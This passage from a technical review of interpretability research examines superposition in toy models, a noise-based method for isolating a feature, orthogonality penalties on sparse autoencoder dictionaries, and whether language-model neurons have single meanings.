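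| 72° | 0.31 | 0.009 | 0.16 |
| 144° | −0.81 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 180° | −1 | 1 | No turning force |

For slight overlaps, the force is almost entirely rotational, as the developers say. An exact antipodal partner feels no turning force at all. The cosine is at its minimum there, so ∇c is zero, and the noise can only shorten the feature. If we ignore the bias and the ReLU, the partner's expected squared error when it is active alone is

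(1 − s)²/3 + σ²s

where s is its squared length. This is smallest at s = 1 − 1.5σ², so noise with σ = 0.5 would reduce the squared length from 1 to about 0.63. The antipodal position is unstable, however, since any slight tilt away from 180 degrees produces a turning force that increases the tilt. Whether the partner turns or fades away depends on whether it has somewhere else to go.

The penalty on the target's false reading is the only one that rotates feature j without also changing its length. If the false reading is above zero, this penalty depends on feature j's angle but not its length, because f(c) is the same for long and short vectors. But the penalty grows with the square of the target's own length, so training can also reduce it by shortening the target.

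The proof has another limit when several features are active together, because it shows that a force is perpendicular to h, which is then a sum of feature directions. Suppose two features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and both are fully active, so h is (1, 1). A force perpendicular to h might point along (1, −1). This force lengthens the first feature and shortens the second, as well as turning both.

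The proof therefore doesn't support the developers' claim that SONI gives a geometric guarantee when features are sparse. Feature lengths stay near 1 mainly because this lowers the reconstruction loss, and the loss can maintain those lengths only if the features still fit.

### Five features become three

SONI's developers took their first example from Elhage and colleagues, whose small introductory model has five features of different importance in two dimensions, too few for all five to be orthogonal. As features become rarer, this model first stores the two most important features at right angles, then the top four as two antipodal pairs, and finally all five as a pentagon. The developers started from the pentagon and chose feature 3 as the target, with features numbered from most to least important.

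After fine-tuning, the target, feature 3, was at right angles to every other feature the model still stored. But features 2 and 4 had shrunk to almost zero length, and feature 2 was more important than the target. The other two stored features must share the only line perpendicular to the target, where they can avoid positive overlap by pointing in opposite directions.

In a regular pentagon, each of the five features has a dimensionality of 2/5, for a total of 2. After fine-tuning, the target has 1, each feature in the antipodal pair has 1/2, and the two lost features have 0. The total is still 2, so the features fill both hidden dimensions as before, but the target now accounts for half of the total. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the model has gone from full representation, in which it stores every feature, to partial representation, in which some features overlap and it drops others.

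The geometry suggests that the two features farthest from the target are likely to disappear. The target's two neighbours are 72 degrees away on either side, so they need to turn only 18 degrees to become orthogonal to it, and they then point in opposite directions. The two far features would have to turn 54 degrees, and each would then point the same way as one of the neighbours. Two rare, independent features that share a direction are hard for the model to tell apart, so the reconstruction loss discourages this. The noise also penalises the far features' own readings about 47 times as much as the neighbours'. With both orthogonal directions taken, the far features can avoid the noise on their own readings by shrinking.

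The developers report that isolation reduced performance only minimally in all their experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of two features out of five. The small scale of the error may explain the difference. Suppose the five features are equally important and p is 0.05. A network that always outputs zero then has a mean squared error of only about 0.017 per feature, because the features are nearly always zero. By a rough calculation, the error is about 0.002 for the pentagon and about 0.007 after isolation. This roughly threefold increase could look small on a plot of the raw error.

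As shown earlier, isolating one of the five features leaves room for only one antipodal pair, whatever the method. In this model, SONI therefore mostly makes the damage from erasing the target happen earlier, during fine-tuning. Erasing feature 3 after fine-tuning doesn't harm the other two remaining features, but the model has already lost features 2 and 4.

The largest cosine alone doesn't show whether fine-tuning made an overlapping feature orthogonal or deleted it. It covers only the features that the model still stores, so either change improves it equally. Counting the stored features before and after fine-tuning would distinguish these cases. In the developers' plots of the Gram matrix, a lost feature appears as a missing dark square on the diagonal.

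### Larger models

SONI's developers repeated the experiment with 20, 400 and 1,600 features. As the number of features grew, they made each feature rarer to keep the average number of active features per input constant. They also adjusted the importances so that the least important feature had about the same importance in every model. The larger models needed more training steps. Fine-tuning used half the learning rate and half the number of steps of the original training. The same noise settings worked well at all sizes.

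The target became nearly orthogonal to the other features in all three models. In each Gram matrix, the off-diagonal entries in the target's row and column were near zero. The developers note that fine-tuning has less overlap to remove in larger models, because directions in a high-dimensional space tend to be nearly orthogonal already. However, they chose targets that initially overlapped with other features more than a typical feature does.

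It is more believable here than for the pentagon that isolating a feature does little harm, because a wide layer can spread the extra overlap over many other features, as the earlier calculation showed. The noise doesn't directly produce this spreading, but spreading reduces the reconstruction loss, which fine-tuning minimises along with the effect of the noise.

When the developers varied the noise strength σ in one model, the largest remaining cosine fell as σ increased, hardly changed over a wide range, and then rose again. The test error rose steadily with σ and the target's length steadily shrank, while its direction didn't change. The developers therefore recommend the smallest σ in the flat range, since stronger noise reduces accuracy without making the target more orthogonal.

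Weak noise does too little to turn the features, which explains the left side of the curve. The right side is less obvious. One possible cause is that strong noise makes each weight update more random, so the directions can't settle precisely. Another is that the target shrinks, so other features cause smaller false readings of it and the reconstruction loss pushes them away from it less strongly.

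### When the target has company

SONI stops working when too many features are active together. When the average number of active features per input, k, exceeded about 1, the target feature collapsed and its largest cosine similarity with the other features rose.

The reason is that f(c) identifies the target only when it is active alone. Suppose the target is orthogonal to every other feature, and it and one other feature are both fully active. The hidden vector then lies halfway between their directions, with c at about 0.71, so SONI adds noise with a variance of σ²/2 along v. All of this noise goes into the target's reading and none into the other feature's, because the other feature's direction is orthogonal to v.

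Orthogonality therefore doesn't protect the target from the noise, and rotating the other features further can't help. The noise on the target's reading weakens only if the target becomes shorter or moves away from v, which stays fixed during fine-tuning. The developers associate these two failures with co-activation.

Another feature can do even more harm when it is weakly active than when it is strongly active. If its value is only 0.2, c is about 0.98, where f is close to its maximum unless the range below 1 in which f is zero extends that far. Widening this range would help with weakly active features, but to cover those with up to half of the target's strength, it would have to start at a cosine of 0.89. Then f would also be zero for any feature within 27 degrees of the target, although these features overlap with it most.

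How often the target has company depends almost entirely on k. With n independent features, each is active with probability k/n. If the target is active, the probability that all the other n − 1 features are absent is (1 − k/n)^(n−1), so the probability that at least one is active is

1 − (1 − k/n)^(n−1) ≈ 1 − e^(−k)

At k = 1, this gives 62% for 20 features and 63% for 400 or 1,600. The average noise on a perfectly isolated target is also easy to estimate if we assume that all active features have the same strength and are at right angles to each other. With r companions, c² is 1/(1 + r). Averaging over r gives the last column of this table:

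| Average active features per input, k | Probability that an active target has company | Average variance of noise on an active target, in units of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.30 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.23 |

Neither column changes abruptly at k = 1, so the limit the developers found is probably not a universal constant. It may depend on the noise strength and the length of fine-tuning.

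The last column even falls at high k, because the target then makes up a smaller part of the hidden vector. But to turn a particular feature away from the target, training needs inputs on which the cosine mostly reflects that feature's direction, and these become rarer as k rises. A feature is active alone on about 37% of the inputs that contain it at k = 1, but on only 14% at k = 2 and 2% at k = 4. On the other inputs, the cosine reflects a mixture of features, and the noise may depend mainly on those that already have the right angle.

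The failure doesn't appear in the smallest models. With five features, k exceeds 1 only if each feature is active more than 20% of the time, and the developers found that superposition disappears in such models before co-activation becomes a problem. With 1,600 features, k = 1 means that each feature is active on only one input in 1,600, and the model can stay in superposition at much higher values of k.

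This restriction is severe even among toy models, since several described earlier average two, eight or 50 active features per input.

The formula also assumes that features are independent. If they aren't, the average number of active features matters less than how often the target is active alongside other features. A target that always appears with another feature would receive noise whenever it is active, however small k is. It would receive none if it always appeared alone, even if other inputs contained dozens of active features. SONI might therefore work for some targets and fail for others in the same network, but the experiments varied only the overall sparsity, so they didn't test this.

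### Direct penalties

Since the noise acts as a penalty on overlap, an obvious alternative is to add such a penalty to the loss directly:

λ Σ_{i≠t} (W_i · v)²

Here λ sets the penalty's strength, and the sum covers every feature except the target. The penalty doesn't depend on the input, so co-activation doesn't affect it. It also needs no random numbers and never penalises the target. It still shortens the features it turns, but using squared cosines instead of squared dot products would solve this. A cosine doesn't depend on length, so the force on each W_i would be exactly perpendicular to W_i, the property SONI's developers tried to prove for their noise.

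The SONI paper doesn't compare its method with either version, although both would be easy to compute in a toy model. A comparison would show whether the noise has any advantage when all the feature directions are known, and how much accuracy the model loses to the noise itself, beyond the loss that isolating the feature makes unavoidable.

SONI is more practical than a direct penalty on W because it needs only one direction, v, and the current hidden vector. The penalty requires a list of every other feature direction, which nobody has for a large network. SONI's developers also consider custom loss penalties generally impractical for language models.

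A penalty can also use hidden vectors. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) adds loss terms that place a chosen concept at a known position during training. For a concept that fits a single direction, one term pulls labelled examples towards a preset direction. Another does the opposite, penalising representations within 90 degrees of that direction. Other terms reserve whole dimensions for a concept or push representations out of them. Only a small share of the examples needs labels.

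The 90-degree rule doesn't penalize a representation that points directly away from the concept, whereas SONI adds the most noise to it. Erasing the concept's direction would remove both members of such an antipodal pair, so the rule alone doesn't make erasure safe. The terms that push representations out of a dimension are closer to SONI's goal.

Labels could also help with co-activation. If they show which inputs contain the target, a method can push only the other inputs away from it. SONI relies on the cosine to detect the target, which fails when other features are active at the same time. Turning off the noise on inputs known to contain the target would be a simple change to SONI, but its developers haven't tested it.

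### Would isolation help with steering or erasure?

Isolating a feature is mainly meant to make interventions on networks more predictable. One such intervention, steering, strengthens a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations. In the toy model, adding αv to h, where v is the target feature's direction, changes reading i by α(W_i · v) before the ReLU. This change is zero for every feature orthogonal to the target, so steering an isolated feature leaves the other readings unchanged.

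The developers haven't measured this benefit, even in the toy model, and it could be smaller in a network where one direction doesn't capture the whole concept. *SCA2*, a project to extend concept anchoring to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, is motivated by this problem. If a network spreads a concept over several redundant directions, a search after training may miss some of them, and suppressing the ones it finds may leave the concept intact. Isolating a direction with SONI would reduce the side effects of erasing that direction, but wouldn't show that erasing it is enough to remove the concept.

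SONI's developers haven't yet applied it to a language model either. They suggest starting with a small transformer and directions found by probes. Checking whether fine-tuning had worked would be hard because the other feature directions are unknown. Adding noise with large batches might also take too much computation. Co-activation could be the biggest obstacle, since a single sentence can involve grammar, spatial relations and several distinct people or things at once. The developers leave open whether this is the kind of co-activation that makes SONI fail.

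## Can features be made nearly orthogonal in a language model?

Nobody has a full list of a language model's features, so researchers who want to make them orthogonal start from an estimated list, usually the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They can reduce the overlap in the dictionary without changing the model, or also train the model to work with the new dictionary.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

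An SAE takes the activation vector h at one point in a model and rewrites it in two steps:

z = TopK(E h + b_E)

ĥ = D z + b_D

The encoder E computes a score for each of n candidate features. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder D is the dictionary, an m × n matrix whose column d_i is the direction of candidate feature i. The output ĥ is a weighted sum of K directions plus a constant, and the SAE is trained to match h as closely as possible. In the toy model's terms, the SAE receives only h = Wx and must estimate both W and x.

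The directions a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns are estimates of the model's features, and they vary between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched directions between separately trained SAEs. Some directions had a close counterpart in the other SAE. Others had none, though many of these were also easy to interpret. The overlaps between an SAE's directions may therefore differ from the overlaps between the features that the model uses.

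### How orthogonal can 65,536 directions be?

The two main experiments in this area both use 65,536 directions for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. By the Welch bound, the largest overlap in such a dictionary is at least

√((65,536 − 2,304) / (2,304 × 65,535)) ≈ 0.02

At least one pair must therefore be more than a degree off a right angle.

Random directions already come close to this minimum on average. Their typical cosine is also about 0.02, and their mean squared overlap is only about 4% above the minimum. Some pairs overlap more by chance, so a random direction has a cosine of about 0.09 with its closest neighbour. A penalty can thus do little to improve on random directions, but it can help an ordinary SAE a great deal, because the SAE's directions are much closer together than random ones.

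### Adapting the model to the dictionary

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, changed both the dictionary and the model. They started with an existing SAE for the activations after layer 13 of Gemma's 26 layers, and set K to 20. They fine-tuned it on MetaMathQA, a collection of maths problems, with this loss:

||ĥ − h|| / ||h|| + λ Σ_{i<j} (d_i · d_j)²

The second term adds up the squared entries below the diagonal of D^T D, so it penalises positive and negative overlaps equally. The full dictionary has about 2.1 billion pairs, which is too many to compute at every step. Miller and colleagues drew 1,024 directions at random at each step and penalised only the overlaps among those, so any given pair comes up about once in 4,100 steps.

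Next, they froze D and inserted the SAE into the model, so that the later layers receive ĥ instead of h. They fine-tuned the attention weights and the remaining SAE weights to predict text from the same collection, using low-rank updates, which take less compute than updating the full weights. The model can adapt to the dictionary during this stage, but the angles between the dictionary's directions can't change.

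Miller and colleagues did this with four values of λ: 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. The measured overlap fell steadily as λ increased. Accuracy on GSM8K, a standard test of school maths, didn't change significantly, and neither did the features' interpretability scores.

However, with the strictest penalty, the dictionary used only about two thirds as many directions as it did without a penalty. The overlap measurements cover only directions that were active on the test data, so some of the improvement may come from overlapping directions that fell out of use. It was also unclear with SONI, the noise method in the previous section, whether features had turned or disappeared.

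### A bound on side effects

Miller and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how much an intervention on one feature can disturb the model's output. They assume that the activations are exactly h = Dx, where x holds the true feature values and the columns of D are the feature directions, each of length 1. The model reads each feature by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction, which gives D^T D x instead of x. A matrix A then turns feature values into scores for the possible outputs, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

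Now increase feature j by δ. In the ideal case, the output changes only through feature j. In the model, the reading of every other feature i also changes by δ(d_i · d_j), as in the earlier calculation for steering. Averaged over all features j, the expected squared distance between the ideal and actual output probabilities is at most

½ ||A||² ( E||(D^T D − I)x||² + δ²(n − 1)μ )

where ||A|| is the most that A can stretch a vector of length 1, and μ is the mean squared overlap between two different directions. The first term is the interference that exists before the intervention, and the second comes from the intervention itself.

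The formula becomes simpler if K randomly chosen features are active, with independent values that average zero and have variance σ²:

½ ||A||² (n − 1) μ (Kσ² + δ²)

Everything then scales with μ, which is the argument for penalising squared overlaps. But SAE activations are normally positive, so they don't average zero.

The bound is also very loose for a large dictionary. With 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, (n − 1)μ can't fall below 27.4, and random directions give 28.4. If ||A||, σ and δ are all 1 and K is 20, the bound is at least 288, but the squared distance between two sets of probabilities can't exceed 2. Miller and colleagues tested the theory on 12 features in eight dimensions. Less overlap reduced the mismatch, although the bound wasn't tight there either.

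The benefit in a real SAE probably depends on TopK selection, which the formula leaves out. TopK discards all but the highest scores, so thousands of overlaps of 0.02 may do no harm, while a single overlap of 0.5 can make the wrong feature active. The bound assumes a purely linear readout, so it gives the same result for many small overlaps as for a few large ones if their squares have the same total.

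### Swapping names

To test interventions in practice, Miller and colleagues found 12 features that represent men's first names, such as Mike and Jason. They took 30 GSM8K problems about men and put each of the 12 names into each problem. Whenever that name's feature became active, they set it to zero and added the direction for one of the other 11 names, for a total of 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 cases. Ideally, the model would solve the same problem with the new name.

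With the strictest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. The old name almost always disappeared in both cases. In one example, replacing "Mike" with a feature related to aquariums made the model write about Aquaman, and it still got the right answer.

Arithmetic accuracy stayed between about 60% and 66% for every penalty and every intervention strength tested. The penalty therefore did no obvious harm, but this doesn't show that it protected the arithmetic, since the swaps were no more harmful without it. Miller and colleagues note that a person's name doesn't affect the correct answer to these problems.

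They also used two more direct measures of side effects. The first is the share of the original answer's tokens that reappear in the same order after the swap, which should be high. The second is the change in how often each SAE feature is used after the swap, which should be low.

| Penalty λ | Original text preserved | Change in features used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
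| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The two intermediate penalties made both measures worse than no penalty, even though they reduced overlap. The strictest penalty improved both only slightly. Miller and colleagues trained one SAE for each value of λ, and their confidence intervals reflect variation between examples, not between training runs. Differences this small could therefore be due to chance in training.

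The evidence that the penalty helps insert a new name is stronger, because the success rate rose with every increase in λ. The same happened in Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model with a different SAE. Results for other concepts were less consistent. For animal swaps in Gemma, the strictest penalty raised arithmetic accuracy from 62.8% to 72.5%, but the share of answers with the right animal rose only from 90.6% to 93.4%. Location swaps were hard to judge because answers to these problems often don't mention the place.

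### Changing only the dictionary

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) trained a more orthogonal dictionary, without changing the language model, to try to fix two common faults in SAEs. In feature absorption, a general feature stops activating on some of its examples. For instance, a feature for words starting with E does not activate on "elephant" because a more specific feature activates instead. In feature composition, the SAE merges independent concepts, such as "red" and "square", into one feature for red squares.

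Both faults create overlap between directions. For example, if "red" and "square" are orthogonal, a direction halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Korznikov and colleagues therefore penalise each direction's similarity to its closest neighbour. At each training step, they randomly divide the 65,536 directions into eight groups, find each direction's largest cosine with another member of its group, and add the average square of these values to the loss.

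Miller and colleagues penalize the sum of all overlaps, whereas this penalty targets only the worst overlap of each direction. Also unlike theirs, it ignores negative overlaps unless a direction has no positive ones, so two opposite directions can coexist.

Korznikov and colleagues compared the result with BatchTopK, a standard SAE, and with Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general features before specific ones. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 70 active features, they found:

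| Method | Average cosine with closest neighbour | Variance explained | Absorption rate | Removal of spurious correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.843 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
| Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.811 | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.836 | 0.095 | 0.322 |

The BatchTopK directions are much closer together than random directions would be (0.354 versus about 0.09), so a lack of room can't explain their overlap. Some of it may reflect related meanings, and some may come from faults like absorption. OrtSAE removes most of the overlap but reconstructs the activations slightly less accurately. With a reduced version of the penalty, training took only 4 to 11% longer than for BatchTopK.

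The benefits for interventions are less clear. The last column shows how well deleting SAE features stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender when it predicts someone's profession. OrtSAE does slightly better than BatchTopK, but Matryoshka does better still, even though its features overlap more. All three methods perform about equally well on RAVEL, which tests whether researchers can change one attribute of something, such as the country a city is in, without changing its other attributes. Low overlap alone is therefore not enough to make edits more precise.

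*C²R* (2026) reports slightly less overlap than OrtSAE, and less absorption. *MetaSAEs* (2026) penalises directions that a few others can together reconstruct. This can catch blends that a limit on pairwise overlap would miss, since an equal blend of 25 orthogonal directions has a cosine of only 0.2 with each of them.

### Has the model's own geometry changed?

OrtSAE doesn't change the model, so it can't make the model's own features more orthogonal. Suppose the model stores two features along (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), which are 60 degrees apart. An SAE could describe the same plane with the orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The SAE's directions wouldn't overlap, but the model's second feature, when active at strength 1, would still add 0.5 to the value read along the first feature's direction.

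A dictionary can also score well without matching the model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These SAEs explained as much variance as a fully trained ReLU SAE, and only 6% less than fully trained SAEs of their own type. Shi and colleagues point out that they also came close to fully trained SAEs on several other common tests. Low overlap between a dictionary's directions, even with good reconstruction, is therefore weak evidence that the model's own features are nearly orthogonal.

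Miller and colleagues changed the model, since every layer after the SAE has to work with sums of 20 dictionary directions. But the concepts these layers use may still overlap. If one concept is an equal sum of d_1 and d_2 and another is an equal sum of d_2 and d_3, the two concepts have a cosine of 0.5 even when all three directions are orthogonal. The penalty also doesn't apply to other layers, where the geometry could stay as it was.

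Researchers could check this by measuring concepts without the dictionary. They could average the activations over labelled texts, as in the study of emotions in the first section, and compare the angles between the resulting directions before and after fine-tuning. They could then add one of these directions to the activations and measure how much the readings of the others change. Adapting the model to a frozen dictionary of random directions would also be a useful control, because it would show how much low overlap achieves on its own. Neither Miller and colleagues nor Korznikov and colleagues report such tests.

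Synthetic data can show whether a penalty moves a dictionary towards the true features or only spreads its directions apart. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a benchmark for such comparisons, with 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions and realistic correlations between features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test OrtSAE, but they tested the matching pursuit SAE from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which picks features one at a time and removes each one's contribution before choosing the next. They found that this SAE used the interference between features to improve its reconstructions without learning the true features.

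Whether features appear orthogonal also depends on which angles we measure. If we add α d_j to the activations, the SAE's score for feature i changes by α(e_i · d_j), where e_i is row i of the encoder. The dictionary overlap d_i · d_j predicts this change only if the encoder and decoder directions are similar. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) therefore penalises e_i · d_j for the top-level features of its hierarchical SAE. This penalty also greatly reduced the number of features that were never used, whereas the strictest penalty of Miller and colleagues increased it.

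*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that SAE directions are approximately orthogonal if we replace the ordinary dot product with d_i^T (DD^T)⁻¹ d_j. This product rescales the space so that the dictionary D becomes a tight frame. If the rescaled directions have equal lengths, their total squared overlap is automatically the lowest possible. In that case, the low average overlap is largely a consequence of this choice of product, although individual pairs could still overlap strongly.

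### Building named concepts into training

Developers can give each concept a direction from the start instead of searching for concepts after training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest example, Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model trained with more than 33,000 named concepts. Just before the output layer, the model splits its activations into three parts: a weighted sum of named concept directions, a similar sum for unnamed concepts, and a remainder. It learns from automatically generated labels which named concepts are present in each passage.

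The output scores are a linear function of the three parts, so one can calculate exactly how much each concept contributes to a prediction. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In experiments across three orders of magnitude of computation, the performance penalty from adding the concepts didn't grow with scale.

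Steerling-8B also has an independence loss, but this doesn't make concepts orthogonal. It penalises the covariance between the named and unnamed parts. If a named concept has direction a and strength x, and an unnamed one has direction b and strength y, the penalty is proportional to

cov(x, y)² ||a||² ||b||²

The penalty doesn't depend on the angle between the directions a and b, so two concepts can point the same way without being penalized if their strengths are uncorrelated. The loss also doesn't compare named concepts with each other. Adding one named concept can therefore still raise the scores of words associated with another.

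*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* does test isolation itself, in small networks that compress and reconstruct colours. The researchers reserved one hidden dimension for red, using labels on only about 83 of 96,064 training examples. They then deleted that dimension and measured the increase in squared error:

| Training method | Red | Cyan | Purple |
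|---|---|---|---|
| Pull red towards its dimension | +0.33 | +0.34 | 0.00 |
| Also push other colours out of it | +0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Deleting red also destroyed cyan, its opposite, in the network trained without the second step, but affected only red among these colours in the network trained with it. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the second network also had an extra hidden dimension and more layers. Each row shows a network chosen from 60 training runs mainly for how selectively the intervention worked, and the selectivity of deletion varied considerably between runs.

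No one has yet tried the method on a transformer, where a concept might bypass the constrained layer through the residual connections. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, nothing can bypass the SAE, because its output completely replaces the activations.

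## Do large trained networks share the geometry of the toy models?

Large language models represent features as overlapping directions, but nobody has directly observed unrelated features arranged in pairs, triangles or pentagons in these models. Much of the recent debate is about whether individual neurons have clear meanings, a separate question whose answer reveals little about the angles between features.

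### Overlap in the output layer

Overlap is easiest to measure in a language model's last layer, called the language model head, because each direction there belongs to a known token (a word or part of a word). The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final hidden vector with that token's direction. There are more than 50,000 tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other.

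In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) asked whether this overlap explains why wider models predict text better. They started with the ReLU toy model and made the i-th most common feature active with a probability proportional to 1/i^α. They controlled superposition through weight decay. Ordinary weight decay made the model drop most of the rare features. A reversed version, which pulls every direction towards length 1, made it store nearly all of them.

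The two kinds of model improved at different rates as their width m increased. If a model drops rare features, its loss is proportional to their total frequency, which ideally falls as 1/m^(α−1) when α is above 1. If a model stores every feature, its loss comes from squared overlaps between features instead, and falls roughly as 1/m unless α is above about 1.5.

Token frequencies in real text have an α close to 1, so if language models dropped rare tokens, their loss should fall very slowly with width. Liu and colleagues fitted the losses of four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), which ranged from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They found that the size-dependent part of the loss falls with width m as 1/m^0.91, close to the prediction for strong superposition. The mean squared overlap between token directions also fell roughly as 1/m.

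This is good evidence that features overlap, but weak evidence about how the overlap is distributed. Random directions in m dimensions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. So does any tight frame with many more directions than dimensions, whether it has many small overlaps or a few large ones. For 50,000 directions in 2,000 dimensions, the average is about 0.0005 in all these cases.

The toy models in this study didn't form polygons either. Their most common features had vectors slightly longer than 1, with small overlaps close to the Welch bound, and the models could store up to about m²/2 features this way. The other features had shorter vectors and larger overlaps. So for thousands of features of unequal frequency, the toy model predicts something closer to evenly spread directions than to pentagons.

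The link to the loss is also indirect. Wider language models are usually deeper too, so they have more room to represent text and also process it better. Liu and colleagues expect the loss from limited width and the loss from limited processing to shrink at similar rates, but they didn't measure them separately. They also treat tokens as the features, which leaves out properties such as the language or tone of a passage.

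If they are right, overlap is useful in real models, and removing it from a whole layer would hurt performance as much as it does in the toy models. They propose encouraging superposition instead, so that smaller models can match larger ones.

### Interference in the weights

If the features in two layers overlap, the effective weight from a feature in one layer to a feature in the next also includes a spurious part. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies this effect by treating the Gram matrix W^T W as a table of connections from each input feature to each reading. The diagonal entries are useful because they carry each feature to its own reading. The other entries are mostly interference.

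The note compares the weights of two models with 100 features in 20 dimensions and p = 0.02, trained with different random seeds. The useful weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic researchers had earlier seen a similar pattern in one-layer language models, in the weights that connect SAE features to output tokens. The similarity suggests that those language models also contain interference weights, though the evidence for it is a comparison of plots. The note carries a warning to treat all its claims with low confidence.

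Olah and colleagues got the toy model's interference weights to match those in the language models by stopping its training early. With full training, the weights became more structured and looked less like those in the language models. At p = 0.25, the fully trained weights clustered at the values for a pentagon's two angles, 72 and 144 degrees. At p = 0.001, they showed no clean geometry, only an upper limit. The toy model most like a language model in these experiments therefore had no clean polygons.

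### Neurons with one main job

Superposition has long been the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, argues that this explanation is unnecessary for most neurons. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

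These percentages depend on the weakest activation counted and on what counts as one job. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step extends the one before, though the final list looks arbitrary. Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and thinks it accounts for most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity.

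The essay also revisits InceptionV1, an early image classifier that supplied some of the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with a better architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but didn't combine unrelated ones. This resembles the merging of correlated features in the toy models, since different kinds of car have much in common.

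Other studies support parts of this picture. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE features do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger Qwen model that sends each token to a few experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or dominant computational role, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

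That sparsity figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A larger model may therefore have more readable neurons and still be harder to follow as a whole.

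Critics make a similar point about scale. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because describing each neuron doesn't explain how thousands of them work together.

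Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output, not only at what makes it fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two questions with little in common, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. It isn't polysemantic by Shone and Dunlap's test, although it looks polysemantic by the usual definition, which concerns what a neuron responds to.

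### Why clean neurons can have overlapping directions

Neither test measures the angles between features. Cammarata's audit counts the two signs of a neuron separately. If a neuron stored two unrelated features as an antipodal pair, the audit would count them as two clean poles, even though the features overlap.

Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, there would still be overlap in the residual stream, the running total that all layers read from and add to. Each neuron in a wide MLP layer adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to this stream. These vectors need not be at right angles to each other, even though the neurons are always at right angles within their own layer, where each is a separate axis.

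In Llama-3.1-8B, each of the 32 MLP layers has 14,336 neurons, while the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. One layer alone adds 3.5 output vectors per dimension, and the whole model adds 112, so most of these vectors must overlap with others. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which suggests that vectors from different layers share one space. But many neurons may express the same concept, so there could be far fewer distinct features than neurons.

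Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a well-trained model close to its full capacity to have something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that compression is more necessary in the residual stream, and that superposition in every layer would create too much noise. Correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also cites results from a method that splits a model's weights into components, in which MLP layers had fewer active components than neurons.

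Researchers could find that nearly all neurons are clean and still have to deal with overlap between features when they edit the residual stream, where most steering takes place. This is a prediction, but it would reconcile most of the evidence.

### Overlap that carries meaning

In the simplest toy models, features overlap because there are too few dimensions to keep them all orthogonal. In language models, some of the overlap instead reflects relationships between concepts, such as the order of the months, which are arranged in a circle.

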